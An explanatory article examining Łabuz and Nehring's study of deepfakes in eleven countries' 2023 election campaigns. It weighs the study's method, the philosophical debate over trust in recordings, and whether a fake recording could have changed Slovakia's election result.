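# Łabuz and Nehring's study of deepfakes in the election campaigns of 2023

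## What did Łabuz and Nehring set out to test, and how?

A deepfake is a recording or image that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence and that looks or sounds real. From 2018 onwards journalists and scholars warned that deepfakes would do grave damage to democracy, either by deceiving voters or by leaving them unable to trust any recording at all. Łabuz and Nehring (2024), in *On the way to deep fake democracy?*, compared those warnings with the election campaigns of 2023. They found press reports of deepfakes in eleven countries' campaigns and concluded that none had decided a result, although two, in Slovakia and Turkey, probably had some effect. The journal *European Political Science* published the article on 26 April 2024. (Cambridge University Press put it online on 1 January 2026, so its page there bears the later date.)

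Mateusz Łabuz is affiliated with Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany and two universities in Kraków. He later studied candidates' own use of deepfakes in *Political Advertising With the Use of Deep Fakes* (2025), written with Strnad. Christopher Nehring, of the journalism faculty at Sofia University in Bulgaria, has also written on disinformation in south-eastern Europe.

### Deepfakes and cheapfakes

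Łabuz and Nehring took their definition of a deepfake from the European Union's AI Act. It covers audio, images or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that appreciably resemble existing people, objects, places or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

Their sample doesn't fit that last condition closely. They deliberately included satire and political advertising, such as clips of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, singing popular songs, which they themselves describe as obviously fake. Other writers define deepfakes differently. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, applies the word to any video made with a recording device and a deep-learning system, whether or not it is convincing. The author Nina Schick reserves it for synthetic media meant to deceive. Habgood-Coote points out that this would exclude the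 well-known demonstration video of Barack Obama, which Schick also calls a deepfake. The number of deepfakes found in a campaign therefore depends a good deal on the definition used.

A cheapfake misleads through ordinary editing without AI, such as cropping a picture, slowing down a speech or splicing two clips together. *Deepfakes, Intellectual Cynics, and the Cultivation of Digital Sensibility* uses the term for manipulation with "cheap, accessible software", a phrase from the researchers Paris and Donovan. Cheapfakes may well cause more trouble than deepfakes. According to Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, fact-checkers struggle more with crude edits and pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. Łabuz and Nehring never use the word "cheapfake", but they concede that one Turkish clip the media called a deepfake was probably two real clips joined together.

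### The prediction

Ovadya (2018), in *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, warned early on of an "infopocalypse", a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas, and asked whether it would hurt civilization more if everyone believed lies or if no one believed anything. A test for one of these dangers can easily miss the other.

Łabuz and Nehring set out to test the idea of an "information apocalypse", for which they cite Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, which brought the word to a wider public. They describe it as a gradual erosion of trust in information and the media that ends by completely blurring the boundary between true and false. In *Deepfakes*, the Kirkus Reviews reviewer suggested that readers who thought election interference was bad should "give it a couple of years". Schick's own timetable was slower. In a podcast interview, *#96* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021),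 Schick attributed fears that deepfakes would swing an election partly to "hysterical media reporting". Schick said that sophisticated video fakes were still harder to make than people thought, and that existing disinformation worked so well that nobody needed them yet. Schick expected ordinary video-makers to match Hollywood studios by the end of the decade.

Philosophers supplied the more careful versions. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from the fact that people learn most of what they know from what others tell them. Recordings make this testimony more reliable in two ways. Sometimes they correct a false statement, as the White House tapes did when Richard Nixon denied knowing of the Watergate cover-up. More often, people describe an event more carefully because they know a camera may have recorded it. Rini calls these two functions together an "epistemic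 backstop". The gravest danger, on this account, is that after repeated public disputes over whether recordings are genuine, people will stop treating any recording as a check on testimony. A fake can start such a dispute even if hardly anyone believes it, and so can a false claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake.

Łabuz and Nehring explain the "backstop" as the *reduced* value of recordings. In Rini's essay, the term refers to the function that recordings still serve, which a reduction in their value would end. The slip matters a little because it makes the theory sound like a general complaint about fakes, when it is a specific claim about what keeps speakers honest.

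Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) puts the loss in terms of information. Fallis borrows an account from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, on which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability. Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Suppose a politician has a 10% chance of having taken a bribe, that a video of it would surface 90% of the time if it happened, and that such a video would surface 1% of the time if it did not. Seeing the video then raises the probability of the bribe from 10% to about 91%:

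$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.91$$

If cheap fakery raises that 1% to 30%, the same video raises the probability only to 25%, so the viewer learns less from it even when it is genuine. Fallis told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that where deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

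### The sceptics

Habgood-Coote disputes three claims in what he calls the Epistemic Apocalypse narrative: that deepfakes will have terrible effects on how people gain knowledge, that they have no precedent, and that the solution is technological. He bases his reply partly on the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold "spirit photographs" made by multiple exposure, a New York newspaper asked who could trust the accuracy of a photograph from then on. American papers continued to print doctored pictures for decades, until press photographers came to treat faking as a breach of professional standards.

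Habgood-Coote uses this history to explain why people believe photographs. Viewers rely on a whole practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, in which people punish cheats. Deepfakes make that practice somewhat less reliable, but it was never free of cheating. He notes that the loss of information Fallis describes is also a matter of degree, so only Rini's argument, that recordings go from being something like direct perception to being merely someone's word, supports talk of an apocalypse.

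Rini had foreseen the objection that society survived Photoshop. Part of the answer is that video grips people more than still images do, and part is that machine learning lets a forger respond efficiently to a challenge, so asking for a second, corroborating recording is much less useful. The dispute is about whether trust in a video rests on the recording itself, in which case easy forgery destroys its basis, or on the people and institutions that handle recordings, in which case much depends on whether those institutions keep working. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, challenges both philosophers and doubts that the technology is well suited to producing believable political falsehoods.

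Simon, Altay and Mercier draw on research on media and persuasion to argue that more fakes would not necessarily reach more people, because demand limits the consumption of misinformation and a small group of very active users accounts for most of it. Most people would not see better fakes either, because they get their news from a few mainstream outlets. They estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misleading content. Personalised fakes would still have to reach their targets, and generative AI does not make reaching them cheaper. Their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, and they accept that effects elsewhere could be larger. That reservation matters somewhat here, since the eleven countries include India, Indonesia and Turkey.

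### Three questions

Łabuz and Nehring complain that nobody has said where an information apocalypse begins, which makes the prediction hard to check. They narrowed it to elections, the subject that dominates public debate about deepfakes, and asked:

1. How did people use deepfakes around elections in 2023?
2. Did deepfakes have a significant effect on the result of any one election?
3. How well does talk of an "information apocalypse" match what deepfakes directly did to election results?

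The third question is precise but narrow. An election result can be evidence against the claim that a fake will swing a vote, but it is almost no evidence about Rini's claim, which concerns trust in recordings and would hold or fail whoever won. The year 2023 is also early for testing these forecasts. Rini was looking five or perhaps ten years ahead from 2020, and Schick to the end of the decade, so both could accept everything Łabuz and Nehring found for 2023 without giving up their forecasts.

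### How they searched

Łabuz and Nehring began by picking out 85 major elections, meaning general, parliamentary or presidential ones, from the Association of World Election Bodies' world election calendars for 2023 and 2024.

In December 2023, Łabuz and Nehring ran Google searches, first for "deepfake AND election" and "deep fake AND election", then for each spelling with a country's name. They went through the results by hand, matched reports to particular elections, and searched further when they found a match. The first round of searches was in English, and they added local media where they could. They also accessed most of the deepfakes directly, and used figures from social media or the press to estimate how many people had seen each one.

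Eleven countries remained: the United States, Turkey, Argentina, Poland, the United Kingdom, France, India, Bulgaria, Taiwan, Indonesia and Slovakia. Łabuz and Nehring learned of the French and British cases by some means other than the searches.

Łabuz and Nehring left out any deepfake without a direct link to a particular election. This removed political deepfakes from Estonia, Germany, Israel, Japan, Serbia and Sudan, among other countries, though they acknowledge that such fakes may also sway voters later and wear down trust in the media.

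### What the design can show

It is tempting to read the figures as a rate: deepfakes in 11 of 85 elections, or 13%. They do not support that reading. The 11 are countries and the 85 are elections. More importantly, a case entered the sample only if a journalist had reported it, usually in English, and if a Google search or luck then brought the report to the authors. Łabuz and Nehring say openly that they may have missed local cases and that some deepfakes circulate only in closed groups. Their own results give a hint of the gap, since the searches missed two of the eleven countries they ended up with. One of the two was Britain, where a fake recording of the opposition leader Keir Starmer had drawn close to 1.5 million hits. They do not explain the miss. (The British election had no date yet, which may have kept it off the calendar.)

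A search for the word "deepfake" can also count clips that aren't deepfakes, because it collects whatever reporters called one. The results include the spliced Turkish clip and an Indian recording that analysts could neither confirm nor rule out as a deepfake. Eleven is the number of countries with reported cases, and the true number could be much higher. Because the search covers only one year, it cannot show a trend, so Łabuz and Nehring rely on other people's estimates for the growth in deepfakes.

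Timing especially weakens the study's test of the second question. The American, British, Indian, Taiwanese and Indonesian elections had not yet taken place when Łabuz and Nehring did their search, so those five countries had no results that a deepfake could have changed. Łabuz and Nehring themselves expected more fakes as polling day approached. Their verdict that no deepfake decided an election is therefore based on the other six countries.

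Łabuz and Nehring say that no suitable method exists for isolating a deepfake's effect on a vote, because deepfakes arrive mixed with other disinformation, so they looked for "a direct and decisive impact". That is a very strict standard. A deepfake that took one point from a candidate who lost by five would not meet it, and neither would one that kept some voters at home without changing the winner. In a very close race one point could decide the result, but ordinary polling error would hide it. "No decisive impact" therefore covers both effects too small to matter and effects that nobody could have detected. Łabuz and Nehring do see some influence in Slovakia and Turkey, but they infer it from the circumstances and mostly present it as opinion.

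Łabuz and Nehring defend their use of media reports by arguing that the apocalypse story came from journalism. This is partly right. Habgood-Coote also traces the story to a run of popular articles around 2018, followed by work from legal scholars and philosophers, and Fallis says the worry appeared first in the news media and on blogs. But Ovadya was a technologist at a university, Fallis and Rini were soon explaining the danger to reporters, and Łabuz and Nehring's own list of those who spread the fear includes scientists and philosophers as well as journalists.

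Even if the story had come entirely from the press, press reports would not be a good measure of how many deepfakes exist or how they affect voters. The defence works for a narrower purpose. By 2023 newspapers were keen on deepfake stories, and a fake that plainly overturned a national election would very probably have made the English-language news. The lack of any such report is therefore fair evidence that no spectacular case occurred in the elections already held. It is much weaker evidence against small fakes in local languages, or against a slow loss of confidence in recordings, which need not produce a news story.

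## What were deepfakes used for, and how common have they been?

Łabuz and Nehring gathered press reports of deepfakes ranging from forged recordings to a flattering election poster. They go through the countries one by one and comment on the purpose of each fake, but offer no formal typology. Going by those comments, people used deepfakes to discredit a rival, make fun of a politician or promote a candidate. Politicians could also exploit the existence of the technology by dismissing an awkward recording as fake.

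In May 2024 Łabuz and Nehring published a follow-up, *The Influence of Deep Fakes on Elections*, with Ferdinand Gehringer for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. They named discrediting opponents and "consensual political advertising" as the two main uses of deepfakes. They did not give parody its own category, which is reasonable, since most parodies either help or hurt the politician they show.

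The table gives the main cases that Łabuz and Nehring describe in the nine countries other than Slovakia and Turkey.

| Country | Case | Use | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hillary Clinton seems to suggest that Democrats could control the Republican Ron DeSantis | Discrediting | Almost 900,000 views |
| United States | Avatar of Francis Suarez, mayor of Miami, for communicating with voters | Self-promotion | None given |
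| Argentina | Javier Milei's images of Sergio Massa as a communist leader | Discrediting, as parody | Up to 30 million viewers for Milei's images |
| Argentina | Massa's campaign posters | Self-promotion | Thousands of views or shares for single images |
| Poland | Cloned voice of the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, reads leaked emails | Discrediting | Tens of thousands of interactions |
| United Kingdom | Keir Starmer seems to swear at his staff | Discrediting | Nearly 1.5 million hits |
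| France | Senate candidate Juliette de Causans's AI-retouched poster | Self-promotion | None given |
| India | Narendra Modi sings popular songs | Parody that works as promotion | Several million views each |
| India | Palanivel Thiagarajan seems to accuse his own party of corruption | Discrediting, if fake | None given |
| Bulgaria | The prime minister, Nikolai Denkov, seems to recommend an investment scheme | Unclear, perhaps fraud | None given |
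| Taiwan | Presidential candidate Ko Wen-je seems to insult a rival | Discrediting | None given |
| Indonesia | President Joko Widodo sings a pop song; in another clip he speaks Chinese | Promotion; unclear | Over 5 million views; over 2 million |

Some of the reach figures count views, while others count hits or interactions. One person can produce many of any of these, and none of them shows that anybody believed the fake. The platform X had labelled the Clinton video as AI-generated, so many of its viewers presumably knew it was fake. But the figures may well be too low, because they cover only the main places where each fake appeared.

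### Attacks and advertisements

Some of the simplest attacks used only audio. The Starmer recording appeared on X during the Labour Party's conference in October 2023, long before any election, and Labour quickly denounced it as a deepfake. In Taiwan, someone sent news organisations a recording in which Ko seemed to call a rival pompous and allege that the rival's supporters had received up to $800. The country's Investigation Bureau confirmed it was fake. Łabuz and Nehring think the method suggests a professional operation, but found the content not sensational enough to swing an election.

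Poland's main opposition party openly published clips in which a synthetic version of Morawiecki's voice read out emails leaked from a government mailbox. A listener might wrongly conclude that Morawiecki had spoken the words aloud, but the clips did not necessarily mislead anyone about what the emails contained. A group supporting DeSantis similarly used a clone of Donald Trump's voice to read out Trump's own social media posts. The Polish media criticised the opposition's clips, which made little impression. A member of the governing coalition replied with an amateurish fake in which the opposition leader, Donald Tusk, admitted to being a fraud, but it drew almost no response.

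The United States had one of the two largest collections of cases, and much of it was comedy. A video of Joe Biden dressed as the transgender celebrity Dylan Mulvaney reached up to several million people, and an endless debate between artificial versions of Biden and Trump gathered nearly 90,000 followers on the streaming site Twitch. Łabuz and Nehring were more troubled by leading politicians who passed fakes on. Trump, for example, shared a fake clip of the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper, and users of Trump's network shared his post more than 5,000 times.

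Bulgaria is a rather weak fit among the study's eleven countries. The Denkov video, which promoted an odd investment scheme involving the Russian oil company Lukoil, looks like ordinary financial fraud using a famous person's likeness. It circulated a couple of weeks before regional elections, which were outside the study's scope. Łabuz and Nehring also mention fake videos of Bulgarian newsreaders, but attribute these mostly to business interests and to smear campaigns without direct political implications.

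Promotional uses ranged from trivial to potentially important. De Causans asked an AI tool to improve a poster and was criticized for the heavily altered result. Suarez, a mayor seeking the Republican presidential nomination, had a poor-quality avatar and soon left the race. In India, AI versions of Modi's speeches in languages other than Hindi reached communities that political debate usually leaves out. Even an accurate translation of this kind can give the false impression that Modi speaks the language. Łabuz and Nehring expect promotional use to grow, because the technology can make candidates look younger and more energetic and let them address each voter personally. They think the legal and ethical problems are understudied.

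A clip can also have a different effect from the one it seems likely to have. The video of Widodo speaking Chinese might show off the president's language skills, but Łabuz and Nehring point out that it could also do damage in a country with strong anti-Chinese feeling. Classifying such a clip requires knowing who made it and why, which researchers often cannot learn from press reports.

### Why Argentina came closest to mass use

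Łabuz and Nehring found a few isolated fakes in most countries. In Argentina's presidential election of October 2023, both leading campaigns made many AI images and responded to each other with more. Massa's staff made dozens, including posters in the style of Soviet propaganda and film posters that showed Massa as a fearless hero. They also portrayed Milei as a zombie and a madman. Milei responded by portraying Massa as a communist. Supporters of both men then began making their own images. Łabuz and Nehring describe this as a kind of arms race and say that Argentina came closest of all their cases to the mass use of deepfakes.

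Most of these images, such as those of a candidate as a zombie, were easy to recognise as fake because they showed things that could not have happened. For the same reason, most of them fall outside the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. Łabuz and Nehring's nearest example of mass use therefore consists mostly of caricatures, and it reveals little about how voters would cope with large numbers of realistic forgeries.

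In at least one exception, a video seemed to show Milei explaining how a business in human organs might work. Łabuz and Nehring judge that its makers clearly meant it to do harm, even though it was marked as AI-generated. They also write that the sheer number of fakes "effectively undermined trust in information", citing as evidence that some supporters called real recordings fake. That is a reason for concern, but partisans have other motives for rejecting embarrassing recordings, and Łabuz and Nehring cite no measurement of Argentines' trust before and after.

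### The Thiagarajan recordings

The Indian case of Palanivel Thiagarajan is a good test of how Łabuz and Nehring classified their material, because the investigation they relied on includes forensic results. Thiagarajan was finance minister of the southern state of Tamil Nadu in April 2023, when K. Annamalai, the state leader of Modi's party, the BJP, released a recording. A voice like Thiagarajan's accused members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording "fabricated". Łabuz and Nehring write that later analysis was inconclusive, but that Thiagarajan seems to have been the victim of a deepfake.

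Łabuz and Nehring mention only one recording, but their source, Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), covers two. The corruption clip was 26 seconds long and low quality. A few days later Annamalai released a much clearer 56-second clip, in which Thiagarajan seemed to disparage his own party and praise the BJP. Reporters gave both clips to Witness, a non-profit that studies the use of deepfakes, which had three teams examine them independently.

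| Team | 26-second clip | 56-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a company that makes and detects synthetic media | Inconclusive | Authentic |
| University of Naples Federico II | Authentic at first, then doubtful, perhaps because of noise | Authentic |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The teams' agreement on the 56-second clip is more impressive because they used different methods. The Naples researchers collected 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiagarajan's speeches and measured how far each clip departed from it. The 56-second clip stayed within their threshold throughout. Reality Defender's analysts heard broken sentences, filler words and changes of emotion that were hard to imitate with speech generators. DeepMedia's detection tool rated the clip authentic with 87% confidence, and the company's chief executive thought it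 would have been difficult to produce English so well in that southern Indian accent with any text-to-speech system of the time.

"Inconclusive" therefore fairly describes the 26-second clip, but not the evidence as a whole. Thiagarajan rejected both clips, and in a later statement accused the BJP of releasing "fabricated audios". If the three teams were right, he dismissed a genuine recording as a fabrication. That would be an example of the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a person gains by passing off a real recording as fake, and Rest of World suggested that it could be India's first high-profile one. There is better evidence for this than for the claim that Thiagarajan was the victim of a forgery, but Łabuz and Nehring mention the liar's dividend only as a wider danger that the case brings to mind.

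It remains unclear whether the 26-second clip was authentic. The longer recording was genuine, which makes it somewhat more likely that the shorter one was too, since somebody evidently had access to unguarded remarks by Thiagarajan. But a forger might release a fake alongside a real recording to make the fake more believable. The tests mainly checked for synthetic speech and might have missed cuts that changed the meaning of real speech.

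Without Thiagarajan, India would still be in the sample because of the Modi clips, so the total of eleven countries does not change, but the number of deepfake attacks becomes less certain. The case also fits poorly with Łabuz and Nehring's rule that a fake must have a direct link to an election, since they concede that the next election was relatively far off.

### More fakes in 2024

Łabuz and Nehring forecast that the number of election deepfakes would most probably rise again in 2024, and that hardly any future election would be completely safe from them. The rise was a fairly safe prediction, given the number of countries due to vote and the falling cost of the tools. They did not forecast that deepfakes would continue to have no decisive effect on elections, and warned against being "overly optimistic" on that point.

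New cases came quickly. Gehringer and colleagues list several from the first weeks of 2024:

- In New Hampshire, a political consultant used an imitation of Biden's voice in automated phone calls to keep voters away from the presidential primary. The calls may have reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people.
- In Bangladesh, a video released just before the vote showed a candidate apparently withdrawing.
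- In Pakistan, AI recordings of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan rallied Khan's supporters, while opponents spread recordings in which Khan seemed to discourage people from voting.
- In Indonesia, an avatar of the late General Suharto took part in political advertising.

Unlike the Starmer and Ko recordings, several of these fakes could work without changing voters' opinions of a candidate. The New Hampshire calls could succeed just by keeping Biden's supporters at home, and the Bangladeshi video could work on people who still preferred the candidate.

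A list of cases cannot show how fast the total grew, especially as more journalists were looking for deepfakes in 2024 than before. Łabuz and Nehring quote an estimate that three times as many deepfakes appeared online in 2023 as in 2022, and eight times as many audio fakes, but this covers deepfakes of every kind, and political ones may be a small share. Gehringer and colleagues write that people in Germany and many other countries still used the technology mainly for fraud and non-consensual pornography.

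Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) is the fullest sceptical account of 2024. They had already argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI misinformation were exaggerated. They conclude that the large effects people had predicted did not occur, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. They argue that AI can damage an election by increasing the quantity of misinformation only if it boosts the production of false content more than that of reliable content, the false content reaches people, and it then persuades them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and, as in their earlier article, see reach as the main bottleneck.

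Their evidence on persuasion comes largely from American political advertising. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If hundreds of professional ads have so little effect, a single deepfake probably won't have much either.

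This is strong evidence against the idea that voters are easy to manipulate, but it doesn't show that every kind of fake is ineffective. An advertisement argues for or against a candidate, whereas a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn gives voters false information they might reasonably act on. The pooled estimate also covers only general elections, not primaries like New Hampshire's. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could have more influence where voters have little other information.

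### The American midterms of 2026

Political scientists at three American universities counted AI advertisements before the midterm elections of November 2026. They first reported 33 ads, 20 of which had appeared since the beginning of April (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By 4 September, they had found 164, with spending of just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The count reached 220 ads and at least $137 million in mid-October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

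The researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looked for signs of AI in the advertising they already tracked. They call the result an undercount because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and AI can be hard to spot. In September, 69% of the ads they had identified had no disclaimer, up from 52% in May. The total may also be too high as a count of deepfakes, because it includes any ad generated or enhanced with AI, whether or not it shows a real person doing something that never happened.

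After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. This implies a 2024 total of only about $62,000, so the multiple mainly reflects how little paid AI advertising anyone had identified before. The $187 million is still modest by American standards, at a little over 1% of the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay give for the whole 2024 election cycle.

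Groups on the Republican side ran 90% of the ads in Deck's summary. The ads were commonly used to discredit opponents. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that AI allowed Republicans to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. These attacks came from campaigns and political groups that paid to show them, whereas many of those in 2023 came from unknown people on social media. The Wesleyan researchers counted only advertisements, so their figures don't show whether anonymous fakes became rarer or more common.

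The forecast of growth therefore holds up well for American advertising. As for the effect on voters, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans suffered heavy losses in races at every level despite their lead in AI ads. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. In June, Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* that a conservative non-profit group had released several AI ads that distorted his words and positions. Talarico won, though the ads may still have lost him some votes.

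## Did a deepfake affect the result in Slovakia or Turkey?

In Slovakia, Łabuz and Nehring singled out a fake recording that spread two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In Turkey, they singled out an alleged sex tape of Muharrem İnce, who left the presidential race three days before the first round in May 2023. Enough figures exist for Slovakia to estimate how large an effect the recording would have needed to change the result. The Turkish case is less clear because the press report that Łabuz and Nehring cite doesn't establish that anyone used AI to make the tape.

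### The Slovak recording

The clip, two minutes and 13 seconds long, showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a well-known investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N. Voices like theirs discussed buying votes in Roma settlements and how to pay Tódová without anyone being able to call it a bribe. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, and the International Press Institute (IPI) traced how the clip spread on Thursday 28 September.

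| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to data stored by the messaging app Telegram |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posts it on Telegram |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová a link |
| 15:58 | Denník N posts a short denial |
| 16:41 | The national police warn of manipulated recordings |
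| 21:51 | The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook's owner, publishes an analysis |

AFP's fact-checker and the interior ministry's centre against hybrid threats both judged the voices artificial, mainly because of their unnatural rhythm and intonation. Neither had a reliable tool for detecting AI audio. Harabin had forwarded the clip from a private account, and it has not been traced further. On the same day, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election in favour of Progressive Slovakia, but the director of the ministry's centre, Daniel Milo, said he could not prove a connection. In January 2024 a prosecutor declined to open an investigation.

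The clip came out during Slovakia's election silence, the 48 hours before a vote when the law forbids campaigning and polling and the media may not report on the election. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), officials could therefore say only that the recording concerned the chairman of one of the parties, and the police warning was equally vague. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call the rule a remnant of the era of legacy media. It restrained newspapers and ministries much more than it did people forwarding a video to their friends.

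Even so, the silence did not prevent a correction. Denník N published its denial 53 minutes after Marček's Facebook post, and AFP published its analysis more than a day before voting began. Nobody seems to know how many of the people who heard the clip also saw a denial.

Other fakes of Šimečka also circulated that week. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Recordings Allegedly Influence Slovakian Election* lists a video of 26 September in which a clone of his voice announced that his party would raise beer prices by 70 to 100 percent. A day earlier, the far-right party Republika had released two videos with cloned voices of Šimečka and the president, Zuzana Čaputová. Meta left them up because they carried a disclaimer. Separating the effect of the vote-rigging clip from theirs would have been hard even with very good polling.

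### How many votes would it have taken?

Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, won 681,017 votes, or 22.94%. Progressive Slovakia won 533,136, or 17.96%, according to results published by the Robert Schuman Foundation. The gap was 147,881 votes.

Suppose that *s* people switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer because of the clip. Suppose also that *t* people changed the gap by one vote each, either because they would have voted for Progressive Slovakia and stayed at home, or because they voted for Smer and would otherwise have stayed at home. A switch counts twice, since one party loses a vote and the other gains it. The clip put Smer first only if

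$$2s + t > 147{,}881$$

With switching alone, that means at least 73,941 people. With changes in turnout alone, it means at least 147,882.

The known audience was about the same size as the second figure. Kőváry Sólymos reports more than 100,000 views on Facebook, about half of them from Marček's posts, another 30,000 from one Instagram post and just over 13,000 on Harabin's Telegram channel. If every one of those 143,000 views had come from a different voter, more than half of the viewers would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Some people presumably watched twice, so the number of viewers was lower. (The Dial gives the Facebook and Instagram figures as numbers of people, which they are not.)

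These views are a minimum, because the clip also circulated on TikTok and YouTube, in closed groups and in chain emails, some of which included a transcript. Milo called what his centre had caught "just the tip of the iceberg". In The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023), an analyst at a Slovak company that tracks disinformation estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had heard the clip.

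The size of the electorate limits how many votes the clip could have changed. If the clip had cost Progressive Slovakia 73,941 votes, the party would otherwise have had about a fifth of the total. Among 300,000 listeners typical of the electorate, roughly 60,000 would then have been its supporters. Even if all of them had switched to Smer because of the clip, Smer would still have come first without it. If one in ten of Progressive Slovakia's supporters who heard the clip had switched, changing 73,941 votes would have required about 3.6 million listeners, but fewer than 3 million people cast valid votes. Progressive Slovakia's supporters probably made up a smaller share of the real audience than of the electorate, because the clip spread especially in Telegram channels that usually support Smer.

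The clip could also have raised turnout among Smer's own supporters, but for that to have put Smer first, more than a fifth of the party's voters would have had to turn out only because of the clip. The clip is therefore very unlikely to have changed which party came first, and Łabuz and Nehring were right to say that it did not decide the election.

Łabuz and Nehring also suggest a subtler effect. They write that a shift of one percentage point might be statistical error, but might also have been decisive for forming a coalition, given the tight race between the two leading parties. The argument is better than it looks, but the electoral threshold and the coalition's narrow majority support it better than the race between the leading parties does. Slovakia divides its 150 seats among parties that pass a threshold, which is 5% for a party standing alone. Fico governed with Hlas, a party led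 by his former deputy Peter Pellegrini, and the far-right Slovak National Party (SNS). Together they had 79 seats, three more than the 76 needed for a majority.

The SNS provided ten of those seats with 166,995 votes, or 5.6%. With about 19,500 fewer votes it would have missed the threshold, and if the other parties' votes had stayed the same, Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 seats between them. A clip that brought 20,000 more nationalists to the polls could therefore have mattered more than one that moved 50,000 votes between the two largest parties. There is no evidence that this happened, and the coalition also depended on Pellegrini, whom The Times described as the kingmaker, choosing to join it. Still, because the SNS passed the threshold so narrowly, Smer's five-point lead doesn't prove that the clip was harmless.

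### What the polls can and cannot show

Much of the talk about a stolen election came from confusing pre-election polls with exit polls. According to Łabuz and Nehring, most polls before the vote had Smer ahead, though the title of Euractiv's *Progressive Slovakia becomes target of AI misinformation, tops polls* (2023) indicates that some did not. The Slovak Spectator reported that two exit polls on election night predicted a win for Progressive Slovakia. One gave the party roughly the 23% that Smer actually received.

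The gap between the exit polls and the count reflects polling error, though some commentators took it as a sign that the deepfake had worked. Exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so anyone the clip had persuaded two days earlier would have shown up in the exit polls as a Smer voter. De Nadal and Jančárik attribute the gap partly to distrustful Fico supporters who refused to talk to pollsters, and Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, gave The Times a similar explanation.

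A comparison of polls taken before and after the clip would be more useful, but the ban on polling during the election silence makes this difficult. Łabuz and Nehring note that Progressive Slovakia suffered no significant decline in the polls in the last days of the campaign. If those polls stopped when the silence began, just as the clip appeared, they cannot be used to measure its effect. According to The Dial, 30% of voters were still undecided a week before the clip began to spread, so support could still have shifted in either direction.

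Valášek also told The Times that, by his party's own analysis, it had been better at winning over undecided voters in the final days, so the clip had not put people off. This is more credible from a beaten party, which has some reason to blame a forgery for its defeat, than it would be from the winners. But The Times gives no figures from the analysis, and the analysis wouldn't show whether the clip had energised the other side.

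### Did the clip bring out Fico's voters?

Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK thought that deepfakes might have affected the result in Slovakia. She told The Times that even if the clips changed no minds, they may have mobilised opponents of Progressive Slovakia. Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation attacks for the party, similarly told IPI that he thought the beer recording drove people to the polls to stop the price rise.

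*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, by Afifi, makes the longest argument for this view, claiming that the fake audio played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters. But Afifi also describes the analysis as speculative and hypothetical because of a lack of data, which seems too weak a basis for that claim. Turnout did rise by 2.7 percentage points from 2020, to 68.4%, an increase of very roughly 120,000 people. A bitter contest over Ukraine and corruption could easily explain that increase, and the turnout figure does not show which party gained. To test the idea properly, researchers would have needed to ask irregular voters soon after the election whether they had heard the clip and when they had decided to vote.

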